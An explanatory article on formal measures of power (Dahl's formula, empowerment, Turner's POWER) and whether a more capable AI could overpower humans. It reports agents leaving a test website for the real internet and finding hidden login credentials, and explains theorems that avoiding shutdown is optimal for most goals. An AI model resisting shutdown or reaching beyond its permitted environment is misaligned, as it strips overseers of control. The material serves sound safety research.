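# Power over the environment, and whether a more capable AI could harm humans more than humans could harm it

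## The question and the terms it needs

Power over the environment is how much an agent can determine what happens around it. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in response to what it senses, such as a person, an animal, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect, including other agents. The subject draws on political theory, the mathematics of decisions and AI research. Many arguments about the danger of advanced AI depend on it, because if a system could steer events much better than people can, and steered them toward outcomes people did not want, people might be unable to stop it.

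The question is whether being more capable than humans would be enough to let an AI system harm them more than they could harm it. The meanings of the words don't guarantee that it would. A chess program can beat every living player and still have no means of hurting any of them, while its owner can delete it in a few seconds. How much each side can harm the other depends on what each can reach, what it has to lose and how well it can defend itself, and skill at tasks is only one influence on these. It may also depend on whether the more capable side acts consistently enough to use its advantage.

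### The 2023 exchange

In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a research scientist at Google Brain, published a blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, arguing against the familiar worry that a superintelligent AI with slightly wrong goals would pursue them with superhuman effect, to the point of overthrowing governments. He pointed out that this would require "supercoherence", his word for behaviour much more coherent, or consistent, than that of any human or human institution. He argued, partly from a small survey of fellow scientists, that smarter agents tend to be less coherent, and concluded that such an outcome is unlikely. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that powerful agents destroy weaker and more coherent ones all the time, on purpose or by accident, as people do to amoebae when they pour bleach down a drain. He thought the stronger agent's lower coherence could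 at most show that the weaker one is in somewhat less danger than the difference in power implies. He also asked how anyone could estimate an agent's power without having already counted its difficulty in being coherent.

Branwen and Sohl-Dickstein were arguing about slightly different claims. Branwen took the post to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also the more coherent of the two, which Sohl-Dickstein had not written. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent AI to cause the kind of harm that industrial accidents and misinformation do, but doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe by steadily pursuing one wrong goal. Branwen's reply still counts against this milder claim, because the worst accident an agent can cause presumably grows with its power. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, another response to the post, found its arguments reasonable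 but too weak to support its conclusion. The remaining dispute is over how much a given loss of coherence takes away from a given amount of power, and nobody can work that out while both terms are vague.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Arguments about AI often move from intelligence to capability, then to power over the environment, then to power over people, without distinguishing them. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) separates them more carefully than most. He uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of mental abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly excludes success at achieving objectives. He notes that a single human without education or help would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, despite having greater mental ability.

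Capability is how well a system performs tasks when it is trying to. Carlsmith calls a system's capabilities advanced if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world when someone does them very well, and his examples include scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. He concedes that the list would change with society and technology. A superb hacker has little power in a world without computer networks. (Usage varies, unfortunately. Sohl-Dickstein told the people who ranked intelligence for him that the question was about "capability" and not about how effectively an entity uses its intelligence, which is closer to Carlsmith's "intelligence" than to his "advanced capabilities".)

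Power over the environment also involves an agent's surroundings. Carlsmith describes power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money and computing hardware are obvious examples. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, an article on rival definitions in political science, describes a related idea, that the essence of power is the ability to restrict outcomes. A person who can do nothing to narrow the range of things that might happen has no control over the future.

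Power over the environment does not automatically bring power over other agents. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for example, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. People sometimes argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that humans should expect a more intelligent AI to control theirs. Carlsmith finds this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

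### Power to and power over

Political theorists worked on power over others long before AI researchers did. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to "do something that B would not otherwise do". Suppose a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual route does have power over the drivers.

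Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities, the chance that B does the thing if A acts and the chance that B does it if A does not:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

In his example, a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M, the professor's power over the student's reading, is 0.98. A's intentions play no part in the calculation. If a father asks his son to stay and mow the lawn, and the request reliably makes the boy go swimming instead, M is negative because the request has the opposite of its intended effect. A powerful but incoherent agent could likewise have large effects that it doesn't intend.

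Dahl doubted that such numbers would add up to a single total. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from staying too long. He thought no one could say which had more power without being ready to treat the two cases as comparable, because no valid rule combines the type of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. Anyone who claims that an AI system has "more power" than humans faces the same difficulty.

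His definition concerns power over people, while another tradition treats power as power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) places Dahl and the sociologist Max Weber in the "power over" group and Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future good, in the "power to" group. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) distinguishes power over, which is a relation between people, from power to, which may involve nobody else.

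A gardener has the power to grow beans whether or not she has neighbours. If she also controls the only water tap on the site, she has power over the man who rents the next plot. Theorists disagree about whether power over others is a separate concept or a special case of the power to do things, namely the ability to impose one's will. If it is a special case, a full measure of power over the environment includes power over people, because people are part of the environment. But the total can grow while power over people stays small. Better tools, for example, might double the gardener's harvest without giving her any more power over her neighbour.

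The tap example also shows that Dahl's definition is too narrow for a question about harm. If she shuts off the water in July, the neighbour may go on doing exactly what he did before and lose his crop. Because his behaviour has not changed, M is zero by Dahl's measure. Steven Lukes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, came closer to capturing harm in 1974 when he said that A exercises power over B by affecting B contrary to B's interests. Power over another agent therefore has to include effects on what that agent can achieve, as well as on what it does.

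### States, actions, rewards and bits

The formal measures of power rely on a few ideas from the theory of decisions over time, which the same garden can illustrate. The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, including what is growing where, how wet the soil is, and which week of the year it is. An *action* is something the gardener can do in that state, such as watering a bed or leaving it alone. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state, but not which one will occur, since it may rain. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, for every state. The gardener's habits are a policy, even if she has never written them down.

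A *reward function* represents a goal mathematically by assigning a number to what happens at each step. If the gardener wants food, the reward for a week might be the kilograms she picks. A gardener who wanted flowers would have a different reward function, even with the same plot, states and actions.

Rewards arrive at different times, and *discounting* is the usual way to weigh them against each other. It uses a discount factor γ, usually a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward that lies t weeks ahead by γ raised to the power t. The value of a policy is then the average, over the possible courses of events, of the sum

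r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is this week's reward, r₁ next week's, and so on. Say the gardener can dig up a row of potatoes now for one kilogram, or wait ten weeks and get four. With γ = 0.9 the later crop counts as 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.4 kilograms, and she should wait. With γ = 0.8 it counts as about 0.43, and she should dig today. What counts as choosing well thus depends on how far ahead an agent cares to look, and some measures of power share this dependence.

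The *bit* is the unit of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit when both answers were equally likely, and learning which of n equally likely possibilities is true gives log₂ n bits. If the gardener's hose has a valve with four settings, each of which soaks a different bed, and she is equally likely to choose any of them, a neighbour who sees which bed is wet learns two bits, because he can tell which setting she chose. If a fault sends the water to the same bed at every setting, he learns nothing, because her choice makes no difference to the garden. Bits also measure improbability. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so if an untended plot would match a harvest only one year in eight, that harvest carries three bits.

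### Coherence

In ordinary terms, coherence is the degree to which an agent's actions serve one consistent set of goals and do not undo each other. A gardener who sows beans, digs them up days later to plant onions, and then regrets losing the beans is incoherent, even if she is good at sowing and digging.

"Coherence" has several technical senses, and part of the dispute comes from moving between them. Sohl-Dickstein explained it to his raters in three ways: how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for every outcome), how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermined itself. These measures can disagree. In the discussion of a 2026 critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one commenter observed that a thermostat looks more coherent than Google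 by the utility-function test because its behaviour is simple, while an agent with many complicated and loosely related goals could pursue them all without undermining itself. Another commenter proposed distinguishing "relative coherence", how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements would achieve, from "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together at all. A large company might have less relative coherence than it had with ten employees but far more absolute coherence. Absolute coherence seems more relevant to judging danger.

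*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower sense. It measures *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. A gardener who sows too early every spring has low error-incoherence, while one who makes a different mistake each year has high error-incoherence. The measure does not show how much either gardener harvests.

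### What an agent could do and what it does

Suppose the best possible policy for the plot would yield 200 kilograms a year, and the gardener's actual habits yield 80. Either number could be used as a measure of her power over the plot. A *potential measure* is based on what an agent could bring about if it chose its actions ideally, and a *realised measure* on what it does bring about with the choices it makes.

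Political theorists are divided in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that definitions like Dahl's define power as its actual exercise, and quotes Lukes's later view (2005) that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality". Dahl's own formula arguably fits either reading, because the professor's 0.98 measures the difference the threat would make, and it stays the same even if he never thinks of making it.

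The choice matters because the gap between 200 and 80 includes everything that keeps an agent from getting the best result its options allow, including incoherence, ignorance and poor judgement. A beginner with the same plot, tools and strength as an expert has the same potential, because potential assumes ideal choices regardless of what the beginner knows. A measure of potential alone therefore does not count an AI system's cleverness, except where that cleverness makes new actions available.

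Sohl-Dickstein came close to the same distinction when he suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that rule, an agent with ten times another's raw capability but a third of its coherence would still be more than three times as effective, and he accepted that effectiveness might rise while coherence fell. The multiplication makes sense only if total capability is measured before any loss to incoherence. An AI system's actual achievements already reflect that loss, so reducing them again for incoherence would count it twice.

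## Power as influence on future states

The garden hose with a four-way valve is an example of *empowerment*, a measure of power that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the later state of the world. The gardener's empowerment over her four beds is two bits, whichever bed she prefers and even if she never touches the valve. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even when they have no bottle to open, because it leaves them better prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness without reference to any particular goal.

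### The formula

For an agent that is about to act, empowerment is

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, or a whole sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between them, the average number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the outcome. It equals H(S) − H(S|A). H(S), the *entropy* of the outcome, is the average of −log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the observer knows the action. p(a) is the probability that the agent picks each action, and "max" means the highest value of I(A; S) over all possible sets of these probabilities. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a sender (here, the agent) can get through a noisy line (the world) each time it is used.

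A correlation between an agent's actions and future states isn't enough to show influence. If a man takes his umbrella whenever the forecast predicts rain, an observer can learn a lot about the afternoon's weather from watching him, but he has no influence on the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action from outside, regardless of what the agent would have chosen, and observing what follows.

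### Counting cells on a grid

When every action has one certain result, H(S|A) is zero and the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, suppose an agent on a large grid can step north, south, east or west, or stand still. Away from the walls, it can reach five cells in one step, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences of moves, but these reach only 13 different cells, because many sequences end in the same place, as north then east and east then north do. This gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three cells in one step, which gives 1.58 bits.

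Salge and colleagues reproduce the original demonstration, in which an agent looks five steps ahead in a maze of ten by ten cells. Scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most confined cells to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best connected ones. Cells with high scores also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, though much of it was more than five steps away. The researchers warn that this need not hold elsewhere, because something just past the agent's horizon could change everything without affecting the score.

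### Computing it when actions can fail

If an action can have several results, counting cells no longer works, and one has to search for the best probabilities, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972.

1. Give every action some starting probability, usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the method can never raise a zero.
2. For each action a, compute d(a), which measures how much its results stand out from the average results: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. The sum runs over the possible outcomes s, and p(s) is the overall probability of s under the current action probabilities.
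3. Average d(a) over the actions, weighted by their probabilities. This is the current estimate of empowerment.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to one, and go back to step 2. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

In the corner of the grid, each of the five actions starts with probability 1/5. Standing still and the two blocked moves all leave the agent in place, so that outcome has probability 3/5, and d for each of these actions is log₂ (5/3), or 0.74. Each open move leads to a cell that no other action reaches, so its d is log₂ 5, or 2.32. The first estimate is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 2.32, about 1.37 bits. Step 4 then lowers the probability of the three actions that leave the agent in place to 1/9 each and raises that of the two open moves to 1/3 each. The three possible cells are now equally likely, every d is 1.58, and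 the search ends after one update. Noisy problems generally take more updates.

### Which failures lower the score

Suppose an agent has two buttons, one that turns a lamp red and one that turns it green. If the buttons always work, the agent's empowerment over the lamp is one bit. Now suppose a wiring fault swaps their effects 10% of the time. An observer who sees a red lamp can no longer be sure which button the agent pressed, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits. Empowerment therefore falls by almost half, to 0.53 bits. At a 50% swap rate, empowerment is zero. If the fault swaps the effects every time, empowerment returns to one bit, because an agent that chose ideally would press the other button.

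Choosing badly does not lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose the wiring is perfect and the agent wants a green lamp, but out of confusion it presses the red button nine times in ten. Its empowerment is still one bit, because the formula takes the maximum over all possible ways of choosing and does not depend on how this agent actually chooses. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) state explicitly in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that empowerment describes what a body can do in its surroundings, and that its controller may achieve less. In the terms of the previous section, empowerment is a potential measure. Unlike poor judgement, a trembling arm does lower it, and this difference will matter when we consider whether incoherence has already been counted.

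### What the number depends on

The same agent in the same place can have very different scores depending on how the calculation is set up, including the time span it covers. A prisoner in the middle of a cell three squares wide and three squares long can reach five squares in one step, as many as someone standing in an open field. Over ten steps, the prisoner can reach nine squares (3.17 bits) and the person in the field can reach 221 (7.79 bits). A very long span can also hide differences between positions. Given 100 steps, the agent in the maze could get from any cell to any other, so every position would have the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Long spans also take a lot of computation to score exactly, since five possible moves at each of ten steps already make nearly ten million sequences.

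An agent's empowerment also depends on what counts as a different state. In another early example, the agent can push a box on the grid. If the agent's sensors register only its own position, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. If they also register the box, the score rises near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent has the same effect on the world in both cases, but under the original definition, an effect it cannot perceive adds nothing to its power. The people in Branwen's bleach example would score zero for killing the amoebae, which they never see. Later authors often use the full state of the world instead of the agent's sensors, which seems better for anyone worried about accidents.

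Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows when it acts. Suppose a lever turns a lamp red or green, and a coin under a cup determines which position gives which colour. An agent that can see the coin has one bit of control over the colour, but an agent that can't see it has none, because either position gives red half the time. In versions of the formula that account for knowledge, ignorance of the situation therefore lowers empowerment, but failing to use what one knows still does not.

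A similar lever shows why it matters whether the agent can react to events as they happen. If someone tosses the coin halfway through, an agent that had to fix all its moves in advance has no control over the colour, while one that can look at the coin before it pulls has a full bit of control. Most early work assumed fixed sequences of moves, which are much easier to handle, and Salge and colleagues expected that allowing reactions would make little difference in most settings. That seems doubtful for a contest between an AI system and people, where much of being clever is responding to what the other side does.

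### Energy, other agents and goals

An agent may have options that it lacks the energy to use. Takahashi and Hayashi define *empowerment per joule* as the highest attainable ratio of information to expected energy use, and they recommend plotting the most information an agent can get within each energy limit. On the open grid, suppose each move uses one joule and standing still uses none. Using all five actions equally often gives 2.32 bits for an average of 0.8 joules. With a limit of 0.5 joules on average, the agent must stand still half the time and gets 2 bits, and with a limit of 0.1 joules it gets 0.67. The ratio rises from 2.9 to 6.7 bits per joule and keeps rising without bound as the limit shrinks, which is absurd. If the agent also uses one joule per step by being switched on, the best ratio is about 1.36. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want every report to state which energy it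 counts, including whether it counts computing and idle consumption. They give no measured value for any machine. For questions of harm, the ratio probably matters less than the total, because a side with energy to spare can waste it.

Other agents also affect what an agent can do. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) model each agent as a sender whose actions carry a signal to its own future state, and treat the other agents' actions as noise in that channel. Their algorithm finds each agent's best allocation of limited effort, given what the others are doing, and repeats this until no agent could gain by changing its allocation.

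Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and connected their tips with an elastic tendon. Each pendulum moved to increase its own empowerment over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. With similar motors, both could stand up together, although each then generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated. When one pendulum was instead set to increase the *other's* empowerment, the other could stand up with a motor too weak to do it alone. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When the agents followed only that tendency, the flock settled on one heading and the agents' average empowerment fell. When they maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite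 directions.

The weaker pendulum lost most of its options even though the stronger one had no aim concerning it. This is a toy system in which the two pendulums were deliberately linked and given the same drive, so it isn't evidence of how often this would happen with real AI systems. But it illustrates how an agent could do damage purely as a by-product of keeping its own options open. Helping one person can also reduce someone else's options. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of the test environments.

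A comparison of two interfaces illustrates that more empowerment does not always help a person get what they want. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. One interface is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight possibilities, so three steps allow 512 different courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other interface lets the person reach any of the four goals with certainty, but allows only 13 different courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A machine instructed to maximise the person's empowerment would provide the useless switchboard.

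Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do prove a guarantee in the opposite direction. If a person can reliably reach whichever of N separate goals she has, her empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits. This is because an observer could tell from what happens which goal she had. Identifying the goal takes log₂ N bits of information, which can only come from her actions. A person with one bit of empowerment, for instance, cannot reliably reach whichever of four separate goals she has. Low empowerment therefore rules out a broad ability to reach goals, but high empowerment doesn't establish one. The state with the highest empowerment was also the one where behaviour revealed most about the person's goal in only 57.8% of 1,000 random simulated environments, even though none contained irrelevant switches. The paper discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted its text and carried out the derivations,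 but anyone can check the switchboard example by counting. POWER, the measure of Turner and colleagues, deals with goals more directly by including them in its definition.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Language-model agents are AI systems that browse websites or operate software by reading and writing text. Counting states doesn't work for these agents because many different sentences can describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained neural networks to estimate an agent's influence on future states from records of agents at work. Their method takes an observation from the record and another from a random number of steps later. One score reflects how well the earlier observation alone predicts the later one, and a second reflects how well the earlier observation and the agent's action together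 predict it. The average difference between the scores estimates, in bits, how much the action adds to the prediction.

Song and colleagues call the result *effective* empowerment, because it is calculated from the actions the agent actually takes rather than from a maximum over its possible choices. Bad choices therefore lower the score, so an agent that goes round in a loop scores low even if better options are open to it. But if an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, an observer who knows the situation learns nothing more from the action, and the agent's effective empowerment is zero, however drastic its effects are. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks, so the agents had reason to act differently in the same place. An AI system that pursued a single aim with complete consistency could score close to zero and still be extremely dangerous.

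On small puzzles, where the values can be counted directly, the estimates tracked the counted values well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings). Song and colleagues also used Blahut–Arimoto to compute the maximum in these puzzles. As the puzzles got bigger, the agents fell further short of this maximum and earned lower rewards. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01 on a grid with movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The agents had the same options with and without the instruction, so these drops reflect how well they used them.

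Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. WebArena is a set of working copies of websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest empowerment on all four sites, at 0.46 to 0.71 bits, compared with 0.36 to 0.55 for OpenAI's o3, but o3 completed more tasks on three of the four. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with a reward that shrinks with every extra step, which favours GPT-4o because o3 usually took more steps. Empowerment and this reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites but no clear relationship on the shopping site, and their correlation over all sites and models together was only 0.39.

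Some high scores came from behaviour that had nothing to do with the task. In 40% of its runs on the forum, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 left the test copy for outside websites such as the real Reddit, which raised its empowerment score while it failed its tasks. On airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, the estimate ranked three sizes of Qwen2.5 sensibly, at 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits from smallest to largest. The order reversed on retail tasks, which all three almost always failed. The smaller models invented varied invalid commands and got varied error messages back, which the estimate counted as influence.

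In the experiment most interesting for safety, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in none. Typing valid credentials had an average score of 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones −0.09 (true mutual information is never negative, but the approximation can be). Nobody had labelled logging in as important for the estimator. A monitor of this kind might detect an AI system gaining access that its operators did not foresee, although one login page is weak evidence, and all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

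### A thousand patterns and one button

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not people would object to it. Suppose one machine can show any of 1,000 harmless patterns on a screen, and another has a single button that releases lethal gas into an occupied room. The first machine has log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of empowerment. The second has 1 bit, because its operator can either press the button or leave it alone.

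One could distinguish states only by whether the people in the room are alive. Then the screen scores zero and the button still scores one bit, so the button correctly ranks above the screen. But the definition of harm now comes entirely from whoever picked the states. The button also scores one bit whether the room holds one person or a thousand, as long as the gas kills either everyone or nobody.

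A better approach is to measure how much the victims' empowerment falls. Salge and colleagues treat an empowerment of zero as equivalent to death, and on that view the button reduces the empowerment of everyone in the room to zero, while the screen leaves it unchanged. This measure would also capture imprisonment, the loss of tools, and what happened to the weaker pendulum, but not pain. It would also count someone as better off if she lost the means to reach every goal she had but gained a large enough board of useless switches.

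## Power as the ability to reach many goals

The useless switchboard scores well on empowerment because that measure does not depend on what anyone might want. Arguments about AI risk usually start from what agents want. Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, so switches unrelated to anyone's objectives would not qualify.

Carlsmith thinks an AI system seeking power is the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to cause a permanent catastrophe. Such a system would work against the people who tried to stop it, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A faulty system that did not seek power could still do a lot of harm, but only with the power it already had, and it would not try to keep that power when people intervened.

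### The formula

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into a number. Their measure, POWER, is the average value an agent could attain from a state, over many possible goals, if it acted optimally:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The agent's present state is s. The reward function R represents one possible goal by assigning a number to every state, and R(s) is the reward for the present state. V*(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy could achieve from s, given the goal R. The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. The measure averages over goals using a probability distribution that its user has to choose.

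Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ puts the remaining rewards on the scale of a single step. If the agent received the same reward r at every future step, the discounted total would be γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor would give r. Without the factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is thus the average reward per step that an ideal agent could expect if it learned its goal on arriving in s, with earlier steps counting for more.

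### A hall with k doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with k doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. It must go through one door at the next step. The reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An ideal agent picks the room with the highest reward and collects that reward forever, so its POWER in the hall is the average value of the largest of the k rewards.

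A random number has probability x of being below x, so all k are below x with probability xᵏ. The largest therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − xᵏ. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives the average of the largest number, 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

| Doors | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |

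The first few doors raise POWER the most. Going from one door to three adds 0.25, while a tenth door adds only 0.009. An agent with one door has no choice, yet its POWER is 0.5, because that is the average value of a room. If the rewards ranged from −1 to 1 instead, its POWER would be zero. POWER values are therefore informative only when compared between states.

POWER ranks the two interfaces from the last section correctly if the goals are realistic. Suppose there are four equally likely goals, each giving a reward of 1 in a different place and 0 everywhere else. A patient person who can reach any of the four places and stay there has POWER close to 1, while a person who has only the switchboard has none. But if every arrangement of the switches gets its own random reward, the person with the switchboard also has POWER close to 1. With random rewards like these, the screen with 1,000 harmless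 patterns would have POWER of 0.999 and the lethal gas button only 0.67. Including goals in the definition therefore corrects empowerment's fault only if someone chooses realistic goals.

### Separate choices and patience

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can miss real differences in control because it considers one future moment at a time. For example, two canteens might each serve soup or salad for lunch and fish or pasta for dinner. In the first, anyone who has soup must have fish later, and anyone who has salad must have pasta. In the second, the two choices are separate. A diner in either canteen can get either of two dishes at any given meal, so her empowerment is one bit in both. But only the second canteen can satisfy someone who wants soup and pasta on the same day. If the reward for each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, a patient regular has POWER of about 0.62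 in the first canteen and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues note that measuring influence on whole sequences of states could also fix this problem with empowerment.

POWER depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose a gardener can stay in her house or visit the shed, but must return to the house after each visit. If she cares only about the next step, she can choose freely between the two, and her POWER in the house is 0.67. If she cares about the distant future, it falls to 0.58, because even when the shed is better, she can spend only half her time there.

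A step that is easy to reverse also barely changes a patient agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states with certainty, in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent can therefore gain or lose much POWER only through changes that are slow or impossible to undo.

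### Instrumental convergence

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012 as the claim that some things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Survival is the standard example, since a destroyed robot can't fetch coffee, prove theorems or achieve any other goal. Other candidates include resources, information and protection against changes to the agent's goals.

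If this is right, people could predict something about an AI system's behaviour without knowing its goals. Turner and colleagues asked when the prediction follows from the structure of the environment alone. They count an action as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

### Why most goals favour open options

Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown, and the right path leads to a corridor with three rooms, each of which the agent can stay in forever. Suppose also that the agent's goal gives each of these four end states a different reward. Whatever the four rewards are, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, a sufficiently patient agent does best to go right. With nine rooms instead of three, shutdown would be best in only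 a tenth of the arrangements.

Turner and colleagues use the same kind of count to define "most". For any goal, they consider every version made by reassigning its rewards among the states. One option tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting goal, at least as many versions favour the first option as the second. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half, unless further conditions rule out a tie.

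Their main theorem applies this count to *long-run patterns*, meaning the share of its time that an agent spends in each state in the long run. It compares two sets of patterns that the agent could reach, under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, and does so perfectly.
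- The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.
- The patterns in these two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be the best one for some goal.

For most reward functions, it is then optimal to end up in the larger set rather than the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an extra pattern that is uniquely best for some goal, a tie across all goals is impossible. A separate result holds for any discount factor but requires a stricter symmetry, in which everything that could follow one action has a counterpart among what could follow the other.

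Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost ends the game. They keep the rules of movement but allow any reward function in place of the usual score. Avoiding the ghost is still optimal for most reward functions, because the player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive and only one by dying immediately.

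The theorem concerns where an agent ends up, and the best route there does not always pass through the states with the most POWER. In an environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, one action leads to a state with POWER of 0.75 and another to a state with 0.67, but the first action is optimal for only a third of goals. An example with the same numbers is a traveller choosing between two roads. One leads to an inn, where she can stay for good or continue to a junction between two towns. The other goes straight to the junction, from which she can't return to the inn. The inn has more POWER because it leaves all three places open to her. But for two thirds of goals the best place is one of the towns, and going through the inn would only delay her.

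Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents. They only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system finds the best policy in a complicated world. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) includes an extension to weaker decision-makers, developed with Prasad Tadepalli. It replaces the assumption of perfect choice with *retargetability*, which roughly means that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another.

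For example, suppose the agent at the fork looks at two of the four end states at random and takes the better one. It often misses the best, but averaged over all 24 arrangements it still chooses shutdown only a quarter of the time, because its choices change when the rewards change. A machine that always shut itself down, whatever its rewards, would not be retargetable, and the argument would not apply to it.

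The extension also puts a lower limit on the strength of the tendency. The proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the amount of power at stake. Turner argues that useful ways of training AI are often retargetable, which is plausible, since developers want to be able to train a system for different tasks. But Turner and Tadepalli presented as speculation the further step that different rewards would give a trained system correspondingly different internal goals.

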